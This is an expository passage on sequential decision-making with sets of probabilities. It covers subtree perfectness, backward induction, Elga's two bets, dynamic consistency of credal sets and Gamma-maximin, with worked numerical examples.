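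An agent has much less room to depart from expected utility if she must ignore past branches entirely, keep to her plans and use the same family of decision rules at every stage. To meet these requirements, she gives up plan reduction, so the order in which she makes decisions and learns of events may matter to her. Preferences of the betweenness type can then depart from expected utility in at most one stage of the tree. The same limit applies to rank-dependent rules, which weight each outcome according to its position between the worst and the best. Gamma-maximin can avoid this limit, and an agent who uses it can meet all three requirements if she evaluates the tree stage by stage with a suitable set of probabilities at each node.

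## Which choice rules give the same answer in both forms

Hammond started from behaviour in trees and derived a complete ranking of options. Huntley and Troffaes worked in the opposite direction. They started with a very wide class of rules for choosing among gambles, including Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, used them to pick whole plans, and checked whether the agent would still make the same choices partway through the tree.

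The choice rule only has to select at least one gamble from any finite set $\mathcal{X}$ of gambles, given any event $A$ that the agent has learned. We write $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A)$ for the selected set. The agent would never choose a gamble outside this set, and she has no further preference among those inside it. She needs neither probabilities nor utilities. In normal form, she applies the rule to the gambles of all the plans in a tree $T$ at once. We write $\operatorname{norm}(T)$ for the set of plans she then accepts.

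### Subtree perfectness

Huntley and Troffaes test for a property they call subtree perfectness, after Reinhard Selten's subgame perfectness in game theory. Selten asked whether an equilibrium of a whole game is still an equilibrium in each part that forms a game of its own. Subtree perfectness similarly requires that a single agent's solution of a tree agree with her solution of each subtree. Suppose she can have scones now or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream, and she plans to refuse the scones and have ice cream. She must then also pick ice cream, and only ice cream, in the case where nobody offered her scones.

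As before, $T(n)$ is the part of $T$ that starts at node $n$. Let $\operatorname{norm}(T)|_n$ contain what each accepted plan prescribes from $n$ onwards. A normal-form solution is subtree perfect if

$$\operatorname{norm}(T)|_n = \operatorname{norm}(T(n))$$

for every tree $T$ and every node $n$ that lies on at least one accepted plan. For the extensive form, let $\operatorname{ext}(T)$ be the tree that is left after the agent has removed the branches she rejects. The condition is then

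$$\operatorname{ext}(T)|_n = \operatorname{ext}(T(n))$$

for every node $n$ in $\operatorname{ext}(T)$, which is Hammond's consistency in subtrees. In both forms, it makes no difference whether she solves the whole tree and then looks at a part of it, or cuts out the part and solves that. Nodes she has already ruled out don't count.

The normal-form condition requires two sets to be equal, so it can fail in either direction. An accepted plan might include a choice that the agent would reject if she faced only the subtree, or she might accept a choice in the subtree that no accepted plan includes. Rules that leave options incomparable typically fail in the second way.

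Huntley and Troffaes show this with three gambles and the rule of pointwise dominance, which rejects a gamble only if some rival pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. Gamble $Z$ dominates $X$, and $Y$ is comparable to neither. The agent can take $Z$ at once or move on to a node $n$, where she chooses between $X$ and $Y$. The walker from the Lake District can supply the numbers if we give her the 0.01 bonus again:

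| Gamble | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| $X$: leave the waterproof | 5 | 20 |
| $Y$: take the waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| $Z$: leave the waterproof, with the bonus | 5.01 | 20.01 |

If she faces only the choice at $n$, she accepts both $X$ and $Y$. In the full tree, $Z$ eliminates $X$, so she accepts $Y$ and $Z$. The only accepted plan that passes through $n$ then prescribes $Y$, and we have

$$\operatorname{norm}(T)|_n = \{Y\} \neq \{X, Y\} = \operatorname{norm}(T(n)).$$

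At the start, her only reason to move on to $n$ is to take $Y$. When she applies the rule again at $n$, it also allows $X$. If she takes $X$, she gets 0.01 less in every state than she would have from $Z$, even though her beliefs and tastes have not changed. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same results under her 90 per cent model.

### The three properties

Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule's normal-form solutions are subtree perfect in all trees if and only if the rule has three properties. (They leave aside trees with branches that earlier events make impossible.)

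The conditioning property is about gambles that differ only in states the agent has ruled out. If $X$ and $Y$ both belong to $\mathcal{X}$ and pay the same in every state in $A$, then

$$X \in \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A) \;\Rightarrow\; Y \in \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A).$$

It would take a strange rule to violate this.

The intersection property is about smaller menus. If $\mathcal{Y} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ and the agent accepts at least one member of $\mathcal{Y}$ when she chooses from $\mathcal{X}$, then

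$$\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{Y} \mid A) = \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A) \cap \mathcal{Y}.$$

If some options disappear but at least one she found acceptable is still available, she accepts exactly the remaining options that she accepted before.

The mixture property is about what the agent would have received if events had gone differently. Let $AX \oplus \bar{A}Z$ be the gamble that pays $X$ if $A$ occurs and $Z$ if it doesn't, and let $A\mathcal{X} \oplus \bar{A}Z$ be the set of all such gambles with $X$ in $\mathcal{X}$. For any event $B$ that leaves open whether $A$ occurs,

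$$\operatorname{opt}(A\mathcal{X} \oplus \bar{A}Z \mid B) = A\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A \cap B) \oplus \bar{A}Z.$$

So before she knows whether $A$ occurs, she must choose among the gambles in $\mathcal{X}$ just as she would after learning that $A$ has occurred, whatever $Z$ is. This is a form of the sure-thing principle.

Two small trees suffice to show that the properties are necessary. One begins with a choice between two subtrees, one offering the gambles in $\mathcal{Y}$ and the other those in $\mathcal{X}$. Since $\mathcal{X}$ includes $\mathcal{Y}$, the whole tree offers exactly the gambles in $\mathcal{X}$. If the agent accepts some gamble in $\mathcal{Y}$ when she faces the whole tree, then some accepted plan enters the $\mathcal{Y}$ subtree, and her accepted plans there lead to the gambles in $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A) \cap \mathcal{Y}$. If she faced that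 subtree alone, she would accept $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{Y} \mid A)$. Subtree perfectness requires these two sets to be equal, which is the intersection property.

The other tree begins with a chance node. If $A$ occurs, the agent chooses from $\mathcal{X}$, and otherwise she receives $Z$. Comparing her plans for the whole tree with her choice after $A$ gives the mixture property. The same tree also gives the conditioning property. If $X$ and $Y$ agree on $A$, the plans that lead to them have the same gamble, so she must accept both plans or neither. She must therefore treat $X$ and $Y$ alike in the subtree.

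To show that the properties are sufficient, Huntley and Troffaes work back from the tips of the tree. Suppose that one of the events $A_1, \dots, A_k$ occurs at a chance node, and that the agent then chooses from the corresponding set $\mathcal{X}_i$. The intersection and mixture properties together imply that

$$\operatorname{opt}\Big(\bigoplus_{i=1}^{k} A_i \mathcal{X}_i \,\Big|\, B\Big) = \bigoplus_{i=1}^{k} A_i \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X}_i \mid A_i \cap B).$$

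The best gambles for the whole are therefore all the combinations of best gambles for the parts. This equation plays the same role as the law of total expectation did for a single distribution, but it involves no numbers. At a decision node, the intersection property implies that the best gambles overall are all the best gambles from every branch that contributes at least one. The conditioning property is needed only to get from gambles back to plans, since several plans can have the same gamble.

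### Why the ranking must be complete

Only a rule that ranks all gambles from best to worst can satisfy the intersection property. To show this, we omit the event $A$ and write $X \succsim Y$ if $X \in \operatorname{opt}(\{X, Y\})$. The rule always selects at least one gamble, so $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$ for any pair.

Suppose that $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, and let the agent choose from all three. If she accepts $Z$, she must also accept $Y$, because she accepts $Y$ from the smaller menu $\{Y, Z\}$ and her choices from the two menus have to agree. If she accepts $Y$, she must accept $X$ for the same reason. She must accept at least one of the three, so she accepts $X$. She must still accept $X$ if $Y$ is removed, so $X \succsim Z$ and the ranking is transitive. A similar argument shows that she accepts exactly the top-ranked gambles on every menu. Huntley and Troffaes trace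 the equivalence to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published it in 1959.

The walker's choices among her three gambles violate transitivity. She accepts $X$ when the alternative is $Y$, and $Y$ when the alternative is $Z$, but she rejects $X$ when she could have $Z$. This is natural for someone who is undecided between two gambles without being indifferent. So an agent can't have subtree perfectness in general and also leave options incomparable. Hammond's theorem has the same consequence, but here it follows without any assumption about probabilities.

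A rule with all three properties also has an extensive-form solution that is equivalent to the normal-form one. One can't always turn a set of accepted plans into a set of accepted branches, as we saw with the walker who accepts only two plans, following the forecast and defying it. The equation for chance nodes excludes such cases, because if the agent accepts one option after a forecast of rain and another after a dry forecast, she also accepts the plan that combines them. She can therefore remove every branch that no accepted plan uses, and the plans that remain possible in the pruned tree are exactly those in $\operatorname{norm}(T)$. The pruned tree is also subtree perfect.

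This equivalence depends on her choosing plans by applying a rule to their gambles. Suppose the walker who accepts only following and defying the forecast chose those plans in some other way. After either forecast she accepts both options, and she might accept both if that decision were the only one she faced, so her solution may still be subtree perfect. Yet no extensive-form solution is equivalent to hers.

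### Finding the best plans from the back

Subtree perfectness is more than an agent needs if she only wants to find her best plans efficiently. If every path through a tree contains $n$ decision nodes with two or more branches each, the tree has at least $2^n$ plans, and applying maximality or E-admissibility to all of them at once soon becomes impractical. She could instead start with the last decisions and discard whatever the rule rejects there. She would then combine the surviving parts at the preceding node, apply the rule again, and repeat this until she reached the root. At each step she has to keep a set of surviving plans, whereas an agent with a single distribution keeps only one number.

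This backward induction arrives at $\operatorname{norm}(T)$ in every tree if and only if the rule has four properties, all of which follow from the three above:

- Backward conditioning is the conditioning property, but it applies only if $X$ is part of some accepted plan in a larger tree.
- Insensitivity to omission means that removing rejected gambles changes nothing: if $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A) \subseteq \mathcal{Y} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$, then $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{Y} \mid A) = \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A)$.
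- Preservation under addition means that a rejected gamble stays rejected when the menu grows: if $\mathcal{Y} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$, then $\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A) \cap \mathcal{Y} \subseteq \operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{Y} \mid A)$.
- Backward mixture keeps one direction of the mixture property: $\operatorname{opt}(A\mathcal{X} \oplus \bar{A}Z \mid B) \subseteq A\operatorname{opt}(\mathcal{X} \mid A \cap B) \oplus \bar{A}Z$.

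Preservation under addition and backward mixture ensure that anything the agent rejects in a subtree can't be part of a best plan for the whole tree, so she can safely discard it early. Insensitivity to omission prevents a bad plan from surviving just because she has already discarded the only plan that beats it. The omission and addition properties are together equivalent to path independence, which lets her split a menu into parts, choose from each, and then choose among the winners.

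In the three-gamble tree, backward induction keeps $X$ and $Y$ at node $n$, compares both with $Z$ at the root, and then discards $X$. It therefore finds the right plans even though subtree perfectness fails. What remains of subtree perfectness is an inclusion,

$$\operatorname{norm}(T)|_n \subseteq \operatorname{norm}(T(n)),$$

so every accepted plan is still acceptable at each node it reaches, but other options may be acceptable there too. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, identify this inclusion with the "principle of optimality" that Richard Bellman introduced in control theory. They suggest that people seldom distinguish it from subtree perfectness because the two almost coincide when the rule ranks options completely.

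The walker's tree illustrates this for maximality. Under her 90 per cent model, after a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof has an expected utility at least 0.9 units higher than leaving it, whichever distribution in the set is right. After a dry forecast, leaving it is better by at least 1.26 units. So of the four newspaper plans, she keeps only the one that follows the forecast, and she compares it with the two plans that do without a newspaper. At a price of 1 unit, she accepts all three. Huntley and Troffaes calculate in their companion paper that she must buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58 units and must not if it costs more than 1.58, whereas with a single distribution her choice switched at 1.2. Comparing all six plans at once gives the same answer at any price.

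### How the rules compare

The table below applies both sets of conditions to five rules, with expected utility for comparison. Interval dominance rejects an option only if some rival's lowest expected value is above the option's highest expected value. For the rules that use probabilities, the table assumes that every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability.

| Rule | Conditioning (both versions) | Omission and addition | Intersection | Mixture | Backward mixture | Subtree perfect | Backward induction works |
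|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gamma-maximin | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Maximality | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E-admissibility | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Interval dominance | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Pointwise dominance | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Maximality and E-admissibility fail subtree perfectness only because they don't rank all options. They have the mixture property because, for any single distribution $p$, two plans that differ only after $A$ satisfy

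$$E_p\big((AX \oplus \bar{A}Z) - (AY \oplus \bar{A}Z) \mid B\big) = p(A \mid B)\, E_p(X - Y \mid A \cap B).$$

If $p(A \mid B)$ is positive, the two sides have the same sign, so under that distribution $X$ beats $Y$ after $A$ exactly when the plan with $X$ beats the plan with $Y$ beforehand. The result carries over to maximality, which rejects an option only if another option beats it under every distribution, and to E-admissibility, which considers each distribution separately.

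If any distribution in the set gives $A$ a probability of zero, a plan with a foolish choice after $A$ can survive, as it could with a single distribution. The lower probability of each event in the tree must therefore be positive. Pointwise dominance avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities.

Gamma-maximin ranks all options but lacks the mixture property, because the branches of a plan can offset each other. Suppose an agent is about to toss a fair coin, and the probability of rain, which doesn't depend on the coin, is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the coin lands tails, she receives 4 in dry weather and nothing in rain. If it lands heads, she chooses between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 in rain and nothing in dry weather.

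After heads, the bet has a lower prevision of 0.75, so she takes the certain 1. But before the toss, the plan to take the bet has a lower prevision of 1.625, while the plan to take the certain 1 has a lower prevision of 1. The bet pays if it rains, which is when she gets nothing after tails, so it protects her against the worst-case distribution. Backward induction rejects the bet at the last decision, which leaves her with a plan that Gamma-maximin ranks below the plan to take the bet.

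Huntley and Troffaes use a similar example against interval dominance. Replace the bet with a gamble that pays 1.5 in rain and 3.5 in dry weather. Its expected value after heads is between 2 and 3, so interval dominance rejects the certain 1. Before the toss, the plan with the certain 1 has an expected value between 1 and 2, and the other plan between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule now accepts both, even though one plan pays less than the other whenever the coin lands heads. Interval dominance is still useful as a filter, because it takes little computation and never rejects an option that maximality would keep. An agent can work backwards with it, then apply maximality or E-admissibility to the remaining plans, and get exactly the right solution.

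No rule for sets of probabilities is subtree perfect in all trees, but Huntley (2011) points out in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles* that some can be in special cases. For example, rectangular sets make Gamma-maximin subtree perfect for one order of learning. Maximality and E-admissibility are harder to make subtree perfect, because they fail whenever the options include three like the walker's.

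### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga uses a pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise probabilities. Someone offers her bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. On bet A, she loses \$10 if a proposition $H$ is true and wins \$15 otherwise. On bet B, she wins \$15 if $H$ is true and loses \$10 otherwise. She knows all this in advance, cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and learns nothing about $H$ between the two offers.

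If $p$ is the probability of $H$, bet A has an expected value of $15 - 25p$ and bet B of $25p - 10$. An agent with a single probability wants A if it is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one of them. Now suppose that her probability for $H$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Plan | If $H$ | If not $H$ | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | $0.4 \le p \le 0.6$ |
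| Take only A | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 | $p \le 0.4$ |
| Take only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 | $p \ge 0.6$ |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

If she considers each bet on its own, maximality and E-admissibility allow her to accept or refuse it. She may therefore refuse both and gain nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her \$5.

In normal form, neither rule allows this. Both accept the first three plans in the table and reject the last. The trouble starts only after she has refused A, when the remaining choice is between B and nothing, and the rules permit either. This is the three-gamble example again, with taking both bets as $Z$, refusing both as $X$, and taking only B as $Y$. Elga has found a vivid instance of the failure of subtree perfectness, and he concludes from it that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. (He doesn't claim that the evidence always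 singles out one correct probability.)

Elga considers several ways a defender of imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. The agent could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, and so take both bets. But then she would have to put a value of exactly \$45 on a ticket that pays \$100 if $H$ is true. If her evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could require an exact price. In his errata, Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that an agent who follows the midpoint rule may not bet like someone with a single probability.

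Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her probability for $H$ to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she would then want B. Elga objects that her choice is no evidence about $H$. If choices were evidence in this way, someone undecided about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

A more promising suggestion is that when she refuses A, she forms a plan to take B and sticks to it. Or one might say that each refusal is rational by itself but the sequence is not. Elga answers both suggestions by comparing an agent who has just refused A with one who was only ever offered B. Each choice about B has the same monetary consequences for both agents. Since they care only about money, he thinks the same choices must be rational for both.

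This step is McClennen's separability, applied to a choice between a bet and nothing. Anyone who agrees with Machina or McClennen that a past option can matter to a rational choice will reject it, and Elga acknowledges that theorists of resolute choice do. His bets therefore don't settle that older dispute, but they show that an agent who uses maximality or E-admissibility has to take a side in it, while an agent with a single probability need not.

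One can also deny that refusing both is irrational. Elga reports that Isaac Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both, because he saw no obligation to optimise against the same distribution in both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In their view, requiring an agent's choices to look good in retrospect as a sequence doesn't help her decide what to do now. They also deny that her decision about B must be independent of her decision about A.

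The point about retrospect would be stronger if Elga's agent could discover the missed \$5 only afterwards, but she knows the terms of both bets before she answers the first. The point about independence is clearly right for an agent who has accepted A, because B then removes her risk. It is less obvious for an agent who has refused A, the case Elga's comparison uses. Any explanation of why she should now take B has to appeal to something other than money, such as her earlier plan.

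The argument also doesn't cover every rule for imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* defends a principle slightly weaker than Elga's, which at least one imprecise model satisfies, though not all do. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that Gamma-maximin escapes his criticism if the agent looks ahead. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because a certain \$5 is better than a lower prevision of −5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing. Foreseeing this, she accepts both, which is also her best plan in normal form. Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

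## When a joint model equals its marginal and conditional parts

Gamma-maximin violates subtree perfectness only because the branches of a plan can offset each other, and how much they can depends on the agent's credal set. With some sets, the branches can't offset each other at all, because the worst case for a plan always combines the worst cases of its parts. These are the sets that are dynamically consistent as models of belief.

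### Two experts

Suppose an agent first learns whether $a$ or $b$ has happened, and later whether a variable $Y$ is 0 or 1. In between, she chooses between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 10 if $Y = 1$ and nothing otherwise. She has consulted two experts:

| | Probability of $a$ | Probability of $Y=1$ after $a$ | Probability of $Y=1$ after $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

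Each expert's figures determine a joint distribution over the four states. The agent doesn't know which expert to trust, so her credal set contains both distributions and all their weighted averages, which together form the convex hull of the two. Under any such average, the expected value of a plan lies between the values that the two experts give it. Its lower prevision is therefore the smaller of those two values:

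| Plan | Expected value, Expert 1 | Expected value, Expert 2 | Lower prevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after $a$, bet after $b$ | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bet after $a$, sure 3 after $b$ | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Sure 3 after $a$, bet after $b$ | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Sure 3 after $a$, sure 3 after $b$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If she uses Gamma-maximin, she plans to bet whatever happens at the first stage. If $a$ happens, the probability of $Y=1$ after element-by-element updating lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so the bet has a lower prevision of 2 and she takes the sure 3 instead. If $b$ happens, the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and she bets as planned. She therefore ends up following a plan with a lower prevision of 3.8, while her original plan had one of 5.0.

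The experts disagree about every number in the first table, but they both give $Y=1$ an overall probability of 0.5. Expert 1 values the bet less than Expert 2 does after $a$, and more after $b$. If the agent plans to bet in both cases, these differences cancel exactly. Once $a$ has happened, the difference after $b$ no longer offsets the difference after $a$.

### Taking a model apart and putting it back together

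A credal set $\mathcal{M}$ is dynamically consistent in the sense of Zaffalon and Miranda if it can be rebuilt from its marginal and conditional beliefs.

Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the possible results of the first stage. The marginals of all the members of $\mathcal{M}$ form a set $\mathcal{M}_1$ of distributions over these results. Conditioning every member on $S_i$ gives another set, $\mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid S_i)$, for each $i$. To recombine the parts, pick any marginal $m$ from $\mathcal{M}_1$ and any distribution $p_i$ from each conditional set, even if they come from different members of $\mathcal{M}$. The recombined distributions are

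$$\Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} m(S_i)\, p_i \;:\; m \in \mathcal{M}_1,\ p_i \in \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid S_i) \text{ for every } i \Big\}.$$

Finally, take the closed convex hull of this set. The model is dynamically consistent if the result is $\mathcal{M}$ again. (In a finite problem where every first-stage result has positive probability, the last step changes nothing, because the recombined distributions already form a closed convex set.)

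In the example, the parts are three intervals. The probability of $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that of $Y=1$ after $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and that of $Y=1$ after $b$ between 0.5 and 0.7. Recombination allows every choice of one number from each interval. With the three numbers as coordinates, the recombined set is a solid box, while the experts' hull is only a curve through the box from one corner to the opposite one. Another corner combines Expert 2's probabilities for $a$ (0.6) and for $Y=1$ after $b$ (0.5) with Expert 1's probability for $Y=1$ after $a$ (0.2). The overall probability of $Y=1$ is 0.32 at that corner but 0.5 for every distribution in the hull, so the hull leaves out a distribution that recombination allows and is not dynamically consistent.

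Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had earlier called credal sets "rectangular" if they contain all such recombinations. In *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003), they point out that a set $\mathcal{M}$ can fail this test only by leaving some recombinations out, because joining any member's marginal to its own conditionals gives back that member. Zaffalon and Miranda say only that their condition "seems to be" rectangularity, but the two conditions are the same for a finite problem in which every distribution gives every state a positive probability.

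One can also state the condition in terms of lower previsions. Let $\underline{P}_1$ be the lower prevision for gambles on the first stage, and let $\underline{P}(X \mid \mathcal{S})$ be the gamble that pays $\underline{P}(X \mid S_i)$ if $S_i$ occurs. The model is dynamically consistent if and only if, for every gamble $X$,

$$\underline{P}(X) = \underline{P}_1\big(\underline{P}(X \mid \mathcal{S})\big) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m(S_i)\, \underline{P}(X \mid S_i).$$

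The left side is never smaller than the right. For any $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$, $E_p(X)$ is an average of the values $E_p(X \mid S_i)$ by the law of total expectation, and each of these is at least $\underline{P}(X \mid S_i)$. In the example, the plan to bet either way has a lower prevision of 2 after $a$ and 5 after $b$. Nesting gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, while the lower prevision under the hull is 5.0.

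The walker's 90 per cent model fails the test too. If she buys the newspaper for 1 unit and follows the forecast, the plan as a whole has a lower prevision of 0.9 × 12.7 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.83. Its conditional lower prevision is 10.27 after a forecast of rain and 13.39 after a dry one. The probability of a rain forecast can be as high as 0.64, so the nested value is about 11.39. The two values differ because the worst distribution for the whole plan puts the remaining 10 per cent of probability on a single state, a dry forecast followed by rain, while the nested calculation puts that 10 per cent in a different place for each of its three parts.

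### Walley's marginal extension

The nested formula comes from Peter Walley's work on building a joint model from its marginal and conditional parts. De Cooman and Zaffalon state his theorem for finite spaces in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. If an agent has a coherent marginal lower prevision (one that satisfies the usual rationality axioms) and a coherent conditional lower prevision for each result of the first stage, then at least one coherent joint lower prevision fits them all. The smallest such joint lower prevision, called the marginal extension, is $\underline{P}_1(\underline{P}(X \mid \mathcal{S}))$.

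To fit the conditional beliefs, the joint model has to satisfy what Walley calls the generalised Bayes rule. Imagine a deal in which the agent buys $X$ for $\underline{P}(X \mid S_i)$ if $S_i$ occurs, and which lapses if it does not. The rule requires this deal to have a lower prevision of exactly zero:

$$\underline{P}\big(S_i\,[X - \underline{P}(X \mid S_i)]\big) = 0,$$

where $S_i$ in the formula stands for 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. With a single distribution that gives $S_i$ a positive probability, this is Bayes' rule.

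The agent's buying prices show why the extension is the weakest possible combination. One example is the plan to bet either way. The agent would pay any price below 2 for the bet after $a$ and any price below 5 after $b$, so she would agree now to buy it for slightly less than 2 if $a$ happens and slightly less than 5 if $b$ happens. She could cover these payments with a gamble that yields 2 after $a$ and 5 after $b$. This gamble depends only on the first stage, and she would buy it today for any price below 3.2. Together, the two purchases give her the whole plan for any price below 3.2, and her marginal and conditional beliefs commit her to no more than that.

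Zaffalon and Miranda generalise this argument from prices to the gambles that an agent finds acceptable. In the marginal extension, she accepts exactly those gambles that are the sum of two parts, one of which may be zero. One part is acceptable given her first-stage beliefs alone, and the other is acceptable after every first-stage result. Combining the conditional purchases requires an additional assumption if the first stage has infinitely many possible results, but in finite problems they can simply be added.

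De Cooman and Zaffalon also give the marginal extension as the lowest expected value over all free recombinations, which is why the test with sets and the test with lower previsions agree. Computing it requires only the extreme points of the sets. In the example, these give eight combinations, two of which are the experts' own. With more than two stages, one applies the lower previsions one after another, starting with the last. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) credits this generalisation to Enrique Miranda and Gert de Cooman, and describes the idea as following the order in which the information is structured.

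A model can be reasonable without being dynamically consistent. If the agent believes that one of her two experts is right, she has good reason to exclude a distribution that takes its marginal from one and part of its conditionals from the other. Her joint model then contains the information that $Y=1$ has probability 0.5, which one cannot recover from the three intervals. If she had instead asked a different person about each interval and had no idea how their errors were related, she would have no grounds for excluding any combination, and the box would be the natural model. Zaffalon and Miranda say the essential feature of a dynamically consistent model is that there are no "logical" ties between the distributions in its different parts. They add that a judgement of independence may change the weakest combination, since there are several notions of independence for sets.

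### Why Gamma-maximin then agrees in both forms

Let us replace the experts' hull with the recombined set and evaluate the four plans again:

| Plan | Range of expected values, experts' hull | Range of expected values, recombined set |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after $a$, bet after $b$ | 5.0 | 3.2 to 6.2 |
| Bet after $a$, sure 3 after $b$ | 2.6 to 4.2 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| Sure 3 after $a$, bet after $b$ | 3.8 to 5.4 | 3.8 to 5.4 |
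| Sure 3 after $a$, sure 3 after $b$ | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The best plan by Gamma-maximin is now to take the sure 3 after $a$ and bet after $b$, and the agent carries it out. Her conditional probabilities have the same ranges as they did with the hull, so she makes the same choices after $a$ and after $b$. Her plan has changed because she no longer counts on the two branches offsetting each other.

The same holds for any rectangular set, and the proof closely follows the one for a single distribution. Suppose every member of $\mathcal{M}_1$ gives every $S_i$ a positive probability. Let $X$ be the gamble of a plan that leads to $X_i$ after $S_i$. By rectangularity,

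$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m(S_i)\, \underline{P}(X_i \mid S_i).$$

Now replace one of the parts, $X_j$, with an option $X'_j$ that has a higher conditional lower prevision, and call the resulting gamble $X'$. Let $m'$ be a marginal at which the minimum for $X'$ occurs. Then

$$\underline{P}(X') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m'(S_i)\, \underline{P}(X'_i \mid S_i) > \sum_{i=1}^{n} m'(S_i)\, \underline{P}(X_i \mid S_i) \ge \underline{P}(X).$$

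Improving any part therefore improves the whole, so a plan is best at the start exactly when each of its parts is best after the corresponding result. At a decision node, the best plans are the best ones from all the branches, because Gamma-maximin ranks all plans. The argument extends to deeper trees because, as Epstein and Schneider note, updating a set that is rectangular over several stages produces sets that are also rectangular.

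The converse is also true. If a model isn't rectangular, some gamble $X$ has a lower prevision above its nested value. Suppose that after each $S_i$ the agent can choose between $X_i$ and a sure amount slightly above $\underline{P}(X_i \mid S_i)$. Once she learns which $S_i$ occurred, she takes the sure amount. But at the start, the plan to always take it has a lower prevision only slightly above the nested value of $X$, so it is worse than the plan to keep $X$ throughout. With the experts' hull, we can offer her 2.1 after $a$ and 5.1 after $b$ in place of the sure 3. She plans to bet either way, which has a lower prevision of 5.0, but takes the sure amount each time, which has a lower prevision of only 3.3. So for a given order of learning, with every result possible, Gamma-maximin gives the same answer in both forms of every tree exactly when the model is dynamically consistent.

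Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, interpret the conflict as a confusion between two games. They use the minimax rule, which is Gamma-maximin stated in terms of losses. In both games, the agent plays against a bookie, who picks a distribution from her credal set to make her do badly. He picks it before the first stage in the first game, and after seeing that stage's result in the second. Choosing a complete plan by Gamma-maximin protects her in the first game, while updating her set and choosing again protects her in the second.

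In our example, the bookie who waits can use Expert 1's probability after $a$ and Expert 2's after $b$. The bookie who moves first must use one expert's probabilities or an average of both experts', and he can't reduce the value of betting either way below 5.0. With a rectangular set, the bookie gains nothing by waiting, since the combination he wants is already in the set.

This interpretation makes the change of mind easier to understand, but the agent still has to decide which game she is playing. Few real decisions involve an opponent who picks the probabilities. If the agent uses the worst case only to be cautious, it is hard to see why it should matter to her when an imaginary bookie moves.

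### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

So far we have assumed that the agent uses Gamma-maximin and updates her set element by element. Epstein and Schneider derive both from axioms about her preferences. Their agent receives consumption in each of a finite number of periods, and what she receives may depend on the state and on lotteries with known probabilities. She has a preference ranking at every point of a fixed event tree, which specifies what she will learn and when. They impose five axioms:

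- Conditional preference: her ranking depends only on what she has learned, and she ignores what an option would have paid in states she has ruled out.
- Multiple priors: at each point, her ranking satisfies the axioms that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler used in 1989 to characterise Gamma-maximin for a single choice.
- Risk preference: her ranking of options that involve only known probabilities doesn't vary with the state, and it is the same from one period to the next.
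- Dynamic consistency: if two options are the same up to now, and she will rank one of them at least as high as the other in the next period whatever she learns, then she already ranks it at least as high. If there is an event she doesn't treat as negligible throughout which she will strictly prefer it, she strictly prefers it now.
- Full support: she treats none of the events that she might learn as negligible.

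The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms require a complete and transitive ranking, so this agent never finds two options incomparable. But they weaken independence. Mixing two options with a common third one must preserve their ranking if the third option has no uncertainty beyond known probabilities. Otherwise, the ranking may change. If she is indifferent between two uncertain options, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either, because a mixture can hedge against her uncertainty about the probabilities.

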